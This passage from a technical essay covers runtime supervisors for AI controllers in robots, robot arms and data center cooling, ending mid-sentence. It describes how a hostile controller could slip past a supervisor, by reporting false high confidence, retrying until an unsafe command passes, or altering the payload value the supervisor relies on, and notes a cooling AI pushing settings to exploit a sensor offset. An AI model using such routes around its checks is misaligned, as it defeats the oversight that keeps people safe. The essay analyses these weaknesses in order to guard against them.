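An AI company may retrain its network every few weeks, and repeating the whole safety analysis each time would be impractical. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when a supervisor's guarantee holds for any primary controller, even a hostile one that knows the machine's exact state and everything the supervisor will allow. The paper is mathematical and includes no experiments.

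One condition is the no-bypass rule, under which a command can reach the motors only through the supervisor. The pendulum satisfies it because the Linux partition has no connection to the motor. The supervisor's rules can also create a bypass. For example, if a supervisor skips its check when the network reports high confidence, a hostile network could avoid every check by always reporting high confidence.

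The other condition concerns what the supervisor certifies. A common method tests each proposed command separately, with some small probability $\alpha$ of accepting an unsafe one. But many planners try again after a refusal, and each try gives the test another chance to make a mistake. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals gets through is

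$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, this is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. It can happen even if the network isn't adversarial, because generating many candidates and using the first acceptable one is a normal way to run a planner.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a misleading sensor reading causes the test to misjudge either all the proposals or none of them, trying again adds no risk. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and their probabilities add up, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. A designer rarely knows which case applies, and so can't infer much about the whole machine from the 5% figure for a single command.

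Wan and colleagues address this problem by certifying a whole set of commands at once. For a robot near a wall, the supervisor might first determine that every speed up to 0.5 meters per second is safe for the next cycle, and only then check the network's proposal. The error probability is then the probability that the set contains any unsafe command, so it doesn't depend on how many commands the network proposes. They prove that certifying the set is necessary and sufficient for limiting the risk of accepting an unsafe command from an arbitrary controller.

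Certifying the set is not enough to keep the machine safe, because the fallback controller also has to work. If the supervisor calculates the set by a fixed rule with no random element, the probability of an accident during the whole run is at most

$$\Gamma + \eta$$

where $\Gamma$ is the probability that the machine's true state ever lies outside the range the supervisor has estimated for it, and $\eta$ is the probability that the safety analysis of the fallback controller and the machine turns out to be wrong. Neither number depends on the network. Engineers could retrain or replace it, even during operation, without a new safety analysis. A bad network would cause more interventions and get less work done, but the limit on accidents would stay the same.

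The rover's side zones fail this standard because a new network with a higher top speed would invalidate the reasoning behind them. The pendulum comes closer to meeting it. Its monitor accepts every command while the index is below 1, so the certified set contains all possible commands. This is sound only if no command can make the pole unrecoverable before the next check, which the missing one-step prediction would have established.

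The number $\Gamma$ has to cover the whole run because small risks accumulate quickly. At 250 decisions a second, there are 900,000 in an hour. If each carries a risk of one in a million, adding them up gives an upper bound of 90% on the risk per hour. Errors also accumulate across sensors. If a supervisor knows each of the pendulum's four quantities with 95% confidence and the errors are independent, it has all four right only 81% of the time.

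In the theorem, "safe" means only that the machine stays within its specified limits. The theorem does not cover the hardest engineering, which is calculating the set of safe commands and showing that the fallback controller works. It also assumes a single supervisor between the controller and the motors, so a car with separate supervisors for the steering and the brakes would need further analysis.

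### When the supervisor cannot see the danger

Certifying a set of commands requires knowing at least the approximate state of the machine and its surroundings. Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any supervisor can achieve when its sensors leave the state uncertain.

Suppose the rover approaches a glass door that may be open or closed, and the lidar beam passes through the glass. Driving on is safe if the door is open and unsafe if it is closed. Let $\alpha$ now be the probability that the supervisor lets the rover drive on when the door is closed, and $\beta$ the probability that it stops the rover when the door is open. A third number, $\delta$, measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two cases, from 0 if the readings look the same to 1 if they never overlap. Then, whatever rule the supervisor uses,

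$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

With the lidar alone, $\delta$ is 0. A supervisor that lets the rover hit at most 1% of closed doors has to stop it at 99% or more of open ones. A more sophisticated rule can't improve on this, because the supervisor receives the same readings whether the door is open or closed.

Adding an ultrasonic sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether the door is open or closed, raises $\delta$ to 0.8, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must add up to at least 0.2. Trusting a single reading makes each of them 10%. To lower the risk of a collision, the supervisor can take two readings and let the rover go only if both indicate an open door. If the readings are independent, the rover drives into 1% of closed doors, but it also stops at 19% of open ones. Two readings of the same pane are unlikely to be independent, so the second would help less.

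Such a machine can still operate safely despite this limit. The owner can keep the rover out of buildings with glass doors, which removes the uncertainty before the rover starts. The supervisor can allow only commands that are safe in both cases, such as moving forward so slowly that touching the glass does no harm. If no such command exists, the supervisor can hand over to the fallback controller.

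### Supervisors that step in too early

A safe supervisor can still make a machine nearly useless if the estimated recoverable region is much smaller than the true one, because the fallback controller then takes over from a network that was doing nothing dangerous. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such interventions on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 meter of a planned path.

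Jäger and colleagues made two changes to the usual design. They calculated a separate region for each range of curvature in advance, because a fallback controller can recover from larger errors on some curves than on others, so a single region that is valid for every curve has to be small. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the controller. During driving, the monitor used only the regions for the curves just ahead.

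They also gave the robot two fallback controllers. One drove at 1 meter per second and could recover from more states. The other drove at 1.5 meters per second and recovered faster on average. The monitor allowed a command as long as at least one controller could recover the robot afterward. During a recovery, it could start with the slower controller and switch to the faster one.

In simulation, a fault reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each run, and the monitor had a lookahead of one 50 ms control step. Over 1,000 runs with each setup, the robot never strayed more than 1 meter from the path. With both fallback controllers available, the robot could stray only slightly farther before the monitor intervened, an average of 44 centimeters, compared with 41 for the slower controller alone and 39 for the faster one.

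The real robot did much worse, straying as far as 11.4 meters with the same one-step prediction. A prediction of ten steps, or half a second, kept it within the limit with either fallback controller alone. With both, it broke the limit in three of 43 interventions, and Jäger and colleagues attribute these violations to switching directly to the faster controller. Only a prediction of 15 steps kept the robot within the limit in every setup, with a maximum deviation of 68 centimeters.

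The calculated regions were correct for the model, but the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead made up for this but led to earlier interventions. The robot's safety therefore depended on a look-ahead distance found by trial and error, not on the calculation. Nesti and colleagues had no trouble without prediction on the pendulum, but its absence looks more serious given that even a one-step prediction was far too short on this robot.

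In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track, with a 12-step prediction horizon. Excluding false interventions at the start and end of the track, the fallback controllers took over about once per run for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 41 centimeters of the path. The test had only three runs, and its prediction horizon was between one that had failed and one that had worked. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case still fits easily into a 50 ms cycle, but Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained why it is so much longer than the average.

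Ending interventions sooner also makes them less disruptive. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design fallback controllers to meet a recovery deadline while covering as large a safe region as possible. If the pendulum's index had to fall from 1 to 0.1 within 100 control cycles, or 0.4 seconds, the fallback controller would have to reduce it by about 2.3% per cycle. If a machine cannot meet a deadline, the designer has to allow more time. Their method also produces several controllers that run at different rates, so the supervisor can save processor time by using a slower one when the state permits.

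The supervisor can also request a new command from the AI before overriding it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design for self-driving cars, whose only response to an obstacle that the AI had missed was a full stop. In the new design, the supervisor sends the AI a list of the limits its command would break, and overrides it only if the new command also fails the check. Wan and colleagues warn about this kind of retry, but it adds no risk here because Bansal and colleagues assume that the check never accepts an unsafe command. The retry does take time, because the supervisor has to wait for the second command.

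Bansal and colleagues also let the supervisor use the AI's lane detection, although they note that safety standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on such unverifiable information. They argue that a fault in lane detection cannot corrupt obstacle detection if neither function depends on the other. Wan and colleagues' analysis suggests a stricter test, in which information from the AI is harmless when it can only remove commands from the certified set, as when the supervisor slows the car because the AI reports a narrow lane. If a misplaced lane boundary could make the supervisor ignore a pedestrian in the car's path, the car's safety would depend on the AI again.

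## Position, speed and force limits on a robot arm

Collaborative robot arms work beside people without a fence, so their supervisors have to allow for the arm hitting someone. Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, publishes the limits its supervisors enforce and the faults they report. One of its larger arms, the UR10e, has six joints, reaches 1.3 meters and carries up to 10 kilograms. *UR10e technical details* (2020) lists a typical tool speed of 1 meter per second.

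An AI planner for such an arm can run on a separate computer and send the arm a stream of target positions. The arm's standard controller turns these into joint movements. A safety controller monitors the movements and can stop the arm.

### From the planner to the motor

A UR10e could not follow the faulty command that Wu and colleagues recorded on the T-shirt-folding robot, a jump of 46 degrees in about a thirtieth of a second. A joint would have to turn at nearly 1,400 degrees per second, and the UR10e's fastest joints are limited to 180. Trying to follow such a jump takes a large torque. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system*, a list of faults, includes one for a joint that leaves its permitted torque range. The list gives jerky targets from external control as a likely cause and recommends checking for noisy sensors and irregular communication.

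A smooth command can also be dangerous. If the planner sends the tool toward a person at 1 meter per second, every joint may stay within its own speed limit, so the engineer who installs the arm can also limit the speed of the tool and the elbow. These limits also cover every point between the two, because no point on a rigid section moves faster than the faster of its two ends. A slow push against a person stays within the speed limits but can reach the force limit.

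Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives a tolerance for most of the limits:

| Limit | Applies to | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | Each joint | 1.15° per second |
| Position and direction | Tool, with position limits for the elbow too | 40 mm and 3° |
| Speed | Tool and elbow | 50 mm per second |
| Force | Tool and elbow | 25 newtons (N) |
| Momentum | Whole arm | 3 kg·m/s |
| Power | Whole arm | 10 watts |
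| Stopping time | Whole arm | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | Whole arm | 40 mm |

Engineers have to allow for these tolerances. To keep the force below 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, they would set the limit at 115 N.

Like the braking condition for the ground robot, the stopping limits apply before the arm has to stop. The safety controller continuously checks whether the arm could still stop within the allowed time and distance, and slows it if it could not.

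An external sensor, such as a laser scanner that detects people approaching, can switch the arm to a second, stricter set of limits. The switch takes up to 500 ms. In the earlier time-budget example, the arm would have hit the hand after 400 ms, so the scanner has to detect people when they are farther away than the hand was in that example.

### Two channels that have to agree

A supervisor with one processor and one set of sensors fails if either breaks. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) explains how robot makers avoid this with two channels, each able to perform the safety function if the other fails. The channels can run on two dedicated processors. To save parts, a designer can build one or both channels into chips the robot already needs for control and communication, but then isolation within those chips matters more.

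Universal Robots' *All Robots Error Codes Directory* shows what the channels compare on the company's older models. The safety control board has two processors, A and B. Each joint has one position sensor on the motor and another on the joint, after the gears. If the gear ratio is 100 to 1 and the motor has turned 1,000 degrees, the joint should have turned 10. A different reading could mean a loose gearbox or a bad sensor. The robot also compares readings from its electrical current sensors, and the safety controller checks that both wires of an emergency stop button switch together.

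Comparing two channels doesn't show which one is wrong, but the arm can stop whenever they disagree. A third channel would let the arm keep working by majority vote, though staying in operation matters more for an airplane than for an arm on a factory bench.

The older models also have several of the watchdogs described earlier. A windowed watchdog and an independent one can reset a processor on the safety board, and the joints have separate timeouts for tasks such as motor control, reading the position sensors and testing memory.

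The channels can agree even when their settings are wrong. If an engineer enters the wrong payload (the mass the arm is carrying), both channels may use that value in their calculations. A checksum, a number computed from the settings, can detect accidental changes to them but not mistakes in the values originally entered.

A running program can also change the payload. The safety system rejects values outside the allowed range, but this check doesn't catch a wrong value within it. A planner with permission to set the payload could therefore alter a number that the supervisor relies on. This would be the kind of bypass Wan and colleagues warn about, and an engineer can prevent it by not giving the planner that permission.

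### Cutting the power

When the safety system detects a fault or an exceeded limit, it cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints. The planner can keep sending commands, but the motors cannot carry them out without power. On the older models, relays switch the power, and the safety board reports a fault if a relay sticks or if voltage remains on the arm after shutoff. Cutting power is safe for an arm bolted to a bench, but a walking robot would fall over.

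The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots assigns them as follows:

| Stop category | What happens | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Broken limit or detected fault |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then power goes off | Emergency stop button |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm, and power stays on | Safeguard stop, for example from a light curtain |

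A category 1 stop is controlled but needs a working controller. After a fault, the controller may not be working, so the safety system cuts the power at once, even though the arm may leave its planned path as it stops. A category 2 stop lets the arm resume quickly after a person has walked past. The safety system must monitor the arm during the pause and treat any movement as a fault.

Stopping the arm does not free a person it has already trapped, because the brakes may hold the arm in place. When the UR10e exceeds its force limit, the standard controller moves the arm back to its previous position, but Universal Robots does not count this movement as part of the safety function. The safety controller allows a fixed time for the movement and then stops the arm.

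### What the 2025 standard requires

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The 2011 edition required PL d or SIL 2 for nearly all of a robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. A robot belongs to Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 250 millimeters per second. Class I robots need only PL b or SIL 1. All others, including the UR10e, which moves far faster than the Class I limit, are in Class II and still need PL d or SIL 2.

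Part 2 of the standard covers complete installations and gives each safety function its own default level. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a protective stop needs PL d or SIL 2, but an emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. That is probably because an emergency stop depends on someone reaching the button, whereas people rely on protective stops every time they approach the arm. Designers can choose a different level if they do a more detailed risk assessment. Hartmann and colleagues describe the annex that lists these levels as binding, but IBF Solutions calls it informative.

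The new Part 1 also requires more than 20 functions, up from a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. On September 7, 2026, the European Union listed both parts under its Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume it meets the legal requirements they cover.

Universal Robots rates each of its safety functions at PL d, with fewer than 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours. That is less than one failure in 600 years of continuous operation, and less than a fifth of the rate SIL 2 allows. The failure rate of any scanner or button connected to the arm adds to this figure. If a scanner contributes 0.3 failures per million hours, the combined rate is up to 0.48.

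None of these figures shows whether a force limit is low enough to protect a hand.

### How the arm estimates force

The torque of an electric motor is roughly proportional to its current. A controller can estimate contact force by calculating each joint's torque from the motor current, then subtracting the torque needed to hold up the arm and its load, accelerate them and overcome friction in the gears. The remainder is the estimated torque due to contact.

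Every subtraction can add an error. If the arm is carrying 10 kilograms and the engineer has entered zero, the missing weight looks like a push of 98 N. Universal Robots lists a wrong payload as a likely cause of false trips. Gear friction changes with temperature and wear. The arm's position matters too, since a torque error of 10 newton-meters corresponds to 10 N at 1 meter from the joint but 50 N at 20 centimeters. A push aimed straight through a joint's axis produces no torque at that joint.

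A force sensor between the arm and the tool avoids most of these errors. The sensor on the UR10e is accurate to 5.5 N, but it measures only up to 100 N and does not detect the arm's elbow pressing on someone. The safety controller instead limits force through the joint torques, continuously calculating how much torque each joint can apply without exceeding the force limit at the tool or the elbow.

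In the model below, the force on a free hand peaks about 4 ms after contact, well before a heavy arm could stop, even with a perfect sensor. The supervisor therefore has to limit the arm's speed before contact.

### Deriving the contact-speed limit

The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots that ISO 10218 has now absorbed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) works through it, treating the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring between them that represents the compressed tissue. The robot arrives at speed $v$, and the body part is at rest.

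The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is

$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

The two masses together then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where $\mu$ is the combined effective mass. The spring has stored this energy. A spring of stiffness $k$ that pushes back with force $F$ holds $F^2/(2k)$, so

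$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

If $F$ is the highest force the body part should experience, $v$ is the highest safe contact speed. The result is the same whether or not the hand bounces off afterward, because the force has already peaked.

The force limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The limits are therefore based on the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury. Because slow pressing is a poor guide to the effects of sudden impacts, the specification doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull and face.

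### The limit for a hand, with and without a payload

Robotiq's *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025* gives 140 N as the current limit on sustained force for hands and fingers. The limit for a brief impact is twice that, 280 N. In the specification's model, a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The robot's effective mass, $m_R$, is the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. The UR10e's moving parts weigh about 30 kg, so its $m_R$ is about 15 kg when it carries nothing.

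For a free hand, $\mu$ is 15 × 0.6 / 15.6, or about 0.58 kilograms. The highest contact speed is then

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.577 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.35\ \text{m/s}$$

With the full 10-kilogram payload, $m_R$ rises to 25 kilograms, but the speed falls only to 1.34 meters per second. The hand is so much lighter than the robot arm that it moves out of the way almost equally fast in both cases.

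A hand pinned against a table cannot move away, so it has to absorb all of the arm's energy. In the formula, this amounts to an infinite $m_H$, and $\mu$ becomes simply the mass of the robot. The payload then matters much more:

| Situation | Force limit | No payload | 10 kg payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Pinned hand | 140 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same 0.13 meters per second for the unloaded UR10e, but also gives 0.26 meters per second if 280 N is interpreted as acceptable during the first half second of contact.

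Applying the specification literally gives a third speed, 0.67 meters per second for a limit of 140 N. Its rules for trapped body parts lower the force limit but leave the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms, as if the hand could still move away. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 710 N on a pinned hand, five times the limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the infinite mass wherever a person could get trapped, and this calculation strongly supports their recommendation.

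### What collision tests found

The model is rough. It leaves out the motors, which may still be pushing during the impact, and it treats the arm's effective mass as the same in every position, although a stretched arm resists a push differently from a folded one.

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) tested this by driving two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, down onto a force-measuring device. It reports lower forces at points farther from the robot's base and at greater heights above it. The specification's formulas significantly overestimated some forces and significantly underestimated others. The study proposes measuring a limited number of points and fitting a map that predicts the force from height, distance and speed. An engineer could then run the arm faster where it hits with less force.

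Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they can be large. In tests where the struck object could not move away, *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) found that one way of applying the formula underestimated the force of the UR10e and another arm, the TM5, by more than 100 N at a central position, which is most of a 140 N limit.

*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 meters per second by an arm with a slightly soft covering, measured with a certified device. The average force was 98 N, with a spread of 44 N. The study concludes that its method is safe under the 140 N limit, but the average does not establish this. If the spread is a standard deviation and the forces followed a bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded 140 N. The study does recommend more precise measurements before real use.

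The 2025 edition also relies more on measurement. Hartmann and colleagues note that it requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures where the arm may touch people. Installers can reasonably start these tests at a calculated speed, but the calculation does not replace the tests.

### Sharp tools

A force limit gives little protection against a sharp tool, because the tool concentrates the force on a small area. A force of 140 N spread over one square centimeter produces a pressure of 140 N/cm². The same force on a screwdriver tip of one square millimeter produces 14,000 N/cm². Keeping the pressure at the tip to 140 N/cm² would mean limiting the force to 1.4 N, but the UR10e's force limit has a tolerance of 25 N, so no setting of that limit could make the screwdriver safe to touch.

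The standard has separate pressure limits for this reason, but the arm does not measure pressure. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the arm's safety system does not protect or monitor the tool. A gripper can also crush a finger while the arm stands still.

The workplace therefore has to be designed to protect people. Engineers can round the edges of a tool, cover it when it is not cutting, or stop the arm before anyone comes within reach. The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and uses "collaborative" only to describe an application, which includes the tool and the task. For example, an arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may need a fence when it holds a knife.

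### The cost in speed

Low limits make an arm slow. Zanella and colleagues calculated speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a lighter arm, without a tool. The arm could average about 1.5 meters per second when it could hit only a person's chest and the person was free to move back. If it could not detect which body part was in front of it, its speed had to be safe for a face. When the calculation also used the standard's fixed estimate of the arm's mass and allowed for the person being trapped, the limit fell to 0.10 meters per second, so a 1-meter movement would take 10 seconds instead of well under one.

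Cameras could recover much of this speed by tracking people and raising the limit when only a chest or shoulder is in the way. But the tracking would then become part of the supervisor, and if a neural network mistook a face for a shoulder, the arm could hit the face at around eight times the permitted speed. An engineer can instead use a certified scanner that measures only distance, letting the arm move fast while nobody is near and applying the worst-case limit when someone approaches. This recovers less speed but doesn't require proving that a network recognizes faces.

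Even without a camera, replacing the fixed estimate of the arm's mass with the true effective mass in each position raised the average speed limit for a face from 0.15 to about 0.22 meters per second in the same calculations. In some positions, the true effective mass is higher than the estimate, so the fixed value would allow the arm to move too fast.

### Learned policies behind the limits

If an AI planner often breaks the limits, the arm will keep stopping. Older Universal Robots models issue a warning that something is wrong with the application after more than 50 protective stops on one joint within eight hours, or about one every ten minutes. Ignoring repeated stops can void the warranty.

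Researchers therefore put a safety filter between the planner and the arm. The filter takes each proposed command and returns the closest one within the limit. If the planner commands 0.5 meters per second toward a pinned hand, the filter might reduce the speed to 0.13. Zanella and colleagues describe several filters that enforce speed or energy limits in this way. As in the Simplex architecture, the planner can be a neural network.

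Another method is an energy tank, a fixed energy budget tracked by the control software. Actions that add energy to the arm draw the budget down, and when it is empty, the controller can add no more. In one experiment that Zanella and colleagues cite, a neural network learned by trial and error to complete a task within such a budget. The tank can also enforce the limit during training, when a network tries many bad movements.

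Choosing the size of the tank is difficult. For a pinned hand, the formula allows $140^2 / (2 \times 75{,}000)$, or about 0.13 joules. Lifting one kilogram by 1.3 centimeters takes the same amount, so a tank of that size would run out almost immediately if it had to supply the energy for lifting. A large tank lets the robot finish its work but also lets it release a dangerous amount of energy at once. Some designs therefore also limit power, the rate at which energy leaves the tank. One recent design can strictly limit either energy or power, but not both at the same time.

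Filters and tanks also depend on the arm's sensors and on a model of its mass, and they usually run as ordinary control software. A filter or tank cannot replace the certified limits unless engineers develop it to PL d, but it can still reduce how often the planner reaches those limits. Zanella and colleagues consider combining these methods with AI planners an open problem, partly because many existing methods fit only one task.

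## Temperature limits on an AI-run cooling system

The supervisor of a cooling plant usually has minutes to act, rather than the fraction of a second that a robot arm's supervisor has. A robot arm's supervisor can always cut the power, but switching off a cooling plant doesn't make it safe, because the machines it cools keep producing heat. Google's data centers are probably the best-known case of AI running such a plant.

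### Two checks on every command

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to data center operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so the next version controlled the plant directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards combinations whose predictions are too uncertain or that break the operators' limits, then sends the most efficient of the rest to the data center. There, the local control system checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out.

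The local check matters more for safety because the first check runs on the AI's side, where one fault or intruder in the cloud could disable both the AI and the check. However, both checks can share a wrong limit or a faulty sensor, as can the two channels on a robot arm.

If the AI violates a limit, the plant automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time and return to the conventional rules, which act as the fallback controller of a Simplex architecture. The handover is gradual to avoid sudden changes in the plant.

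In 2018, Google reported energy savings of 12% when direct control began and around 30% nine months later, compared with the plant's past performance. It gave up some savings for safety by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than necessary. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim, that the 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, was criticized because it wasn't peer reviewed or reproducible. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system automatically switched to the neutral state, which would reveal more about the supervisor than the energy savings do.

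### Why the conventional rules are the safe state

After Hurricane Sandy cut power to Lower Manhattan in 2012, one New York data center ran on generators for three days. When the generators began to falter, staff shut down part of the cooling to keep the rest of the site running. Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On, But the CRACs Are Off* reports that the temperature inside soon passed 100°F (38°C).

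Servers and walls absorb some of the heat, as Schneider Electric's *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* explains, but they may not delay overheating for long. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* cites a Dell paper on a room with 150 watts of equipment per square foot. Starting the room 6.7°C cooler gave only about 45 more seconds before the air entering the servers reached 35°C. That is roughly 9°C per minute, so a room that starts at 25°C would reach 35°C in little more than a minute. Liquid-cooled sites can have even less time. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* warns that water temperatures in high-density data centers rise within seconds of a power outage.

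An AI that sends a command every five minutes is far too slow to respond to a complete loss of cooling, so equipment on site has to respond without waiting for commands from the cloud.

The AI's signal can also disappear while the plant is working normally. Holding the last command is then risky because conditions may have changed since the AI sent it. A warm water setting chosen on a cool morning, with the servers nearly idle, may be dangerous by the afternoon. The Camry's engine computer had the same weakness when it kept applying an old throttle command. An expiry time on each command solves the problem. If no new command arrives within, say, 11 minutes, the local system returns to its default settings and conventional rules, which respond to the current temperature. That limit allows for two cycles with a minute to spare, so one lost message causes no interruption.

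Gamble and Gao list constant communication with the cloud as a safety mechanism but do not say what happens when that communication fails. Gao now runs Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for cooling. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Phaidra's system switches back to a site's original controls if the network fails or sensors drift.

A gradual handover can be too slow in an emergency. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes an AI controller for hotel cooling that can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. At that rate, a closed valve takes at least 50 minutes to open fully. A hotel room can probably tolerate that delay, but in a data center the emergency response would have to bypass such a limit.

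### Two buildings under AI control

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in much more detail. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a building controls supplier, to run the chillers that cool water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

The software, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements every five minutes and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. In each cycle it generated around 100,000 candidate commands, all of which satisfied 59 limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities that also had limits.

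The software allowed for uncertainty by adding the spread of the ten predictions to their average. If the water must stay below 7.2°C and the average prediction is 6.9°C, a spread of 0.2°C gives a total of 7.1°C and the candidate passes. A spread of 0.5°C gives 7.4°C, and the software discards the candidate. This method made the software more cautious when the networks disagreed, but it didn't help when all ten made the same mistake. BCOOLER could therefore guarantee the 59 limits on settings but not the 24 on measurements. The building's own control system also ran safety checks and could change a command before sending it to the equipment.

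Limits on individual settings can miss bad combinations. At one site, BCOOLER's range was zero to three for the number of chillers running normally, and also for the number in free cooling mode, in which cold weather cools the water without the compressors. Zero is sometimes right for either setting, but if both are zero, no chiller is cooling the water, and only a limit on the combination would catch this.

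Luo and colleagues used fixed rules based on expert advice and past data, rather than the networks, to choose the number of chillers. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a bad decision by the networks could have lasted a long time.

In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and Trane's conventional rules controlled the cooling on alternate days. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, so their results are stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance. BCOOLER stayed within the limits about as often as the conventional rules did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

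The conventional rules controlled the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to give BCOOLER control. The plant returned to those rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no command. On some cycles, conflicting limits ruled out every candidate action, and engineers had to work out which limits to relax.

The paper describes many sensor problems but no loss of communication. Some readings were missing, stuck, physically implausible or jumped suddenly. For short gaps, the software filled in a recent reading from the same sensor. Automatic checks caught many of the other problems, but the team found some only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the plant had removed it from control.

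### Deriving the trip temperature

In a cooling plant, the time budget from the first section becomes a temperature margin. If the air warms at a rate $r$ while the monitor detects the problem and the backup cooling starts, the monitor has to trip at

$$T_{\text{trip}} = T_{\text{max}} - r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}})$$

Suppose the air entering the servers is normally at 25°C and must not exceed 35°C. A bad command stops the pumps, and the air warms by 0.15°C per second. The monitor takes a reading every 10 seconds and acts after two readings in a row above the trip temperature, so detection takes up to 20 seconds. Backup pumps and fans need another 30 seconds to stop the rise. The air can warm by 7.5°C in those 50 seconds, so the monitor has to trip at 27.5°C or below.

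A badly chosen water temperature causes damage more slowly but takes longer to correct. If the air warms by half a degree per minute and the chillers need eight minutes to cool the water again, the trip temperature is about 30.8°C. If the monitor ran once every five minutes, as the AI does, detection could take five minutes instead of 20 seconds, and the trip temperature would fall to 28.5°C.

A single fixed trip temperature has to be low enough to catch the fastest fault in time, so it will cause some false trips during slow, harmless rises. A monitor could instead adjust the trip temperature to the estimated heating rate, but this would make the monitor sensitive to small measurement errors. If two readings 10 seconds apart are off by 0.1°C relative to each other, a temperature predicted from them 50 seconds ahead is off by 0.5°C.

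### Slow and drifting sensors

A temperature probe has to warm up before it can register a change. In the usual simple model, its reading covers about 63% of a sudden jump within a time $\tau$. When the temperature rises at a steady rate $r$, the reading eventually trails the true temperature by $r\tau$. With a $\tau$ of 30 seconds and the pumps stopped, the reading is 4.5°C too low.

In the example, the slow probe would show 27.5°C when the air had already reached 30.7°C, and the air would peak at about 38°C. To compensate, the monitor would have to trip at 25.6°C, so close to the normal temperature that false trips would be common. A probe with a $\tau$ of 5 seconds would allow a trip temperature of about 26.8°C.

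Sensor drift makes a reading wrong even when the temperature is steady. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, the water leaving the main supply pipe had to stay below 45°F (7.2°C), as measured by a sensor there. The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F (1.1°C) higher than the pipe sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45°F.

This saved energy and did no harm if the chillers' sensors were wrong, but if the sensor on the pipe was wrong, the water really was 2°F too warm. BCOOLER would have received the same readings either way. Software that minimizes energy use tends to run a plant up to its limits, so an error in the sensor used to enforce a limit easily becomes an error in the real temperature.

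Both effects belong in the margin. If $e$ is the largest sensor error that could go unnoticed, a cautious trip temperature is

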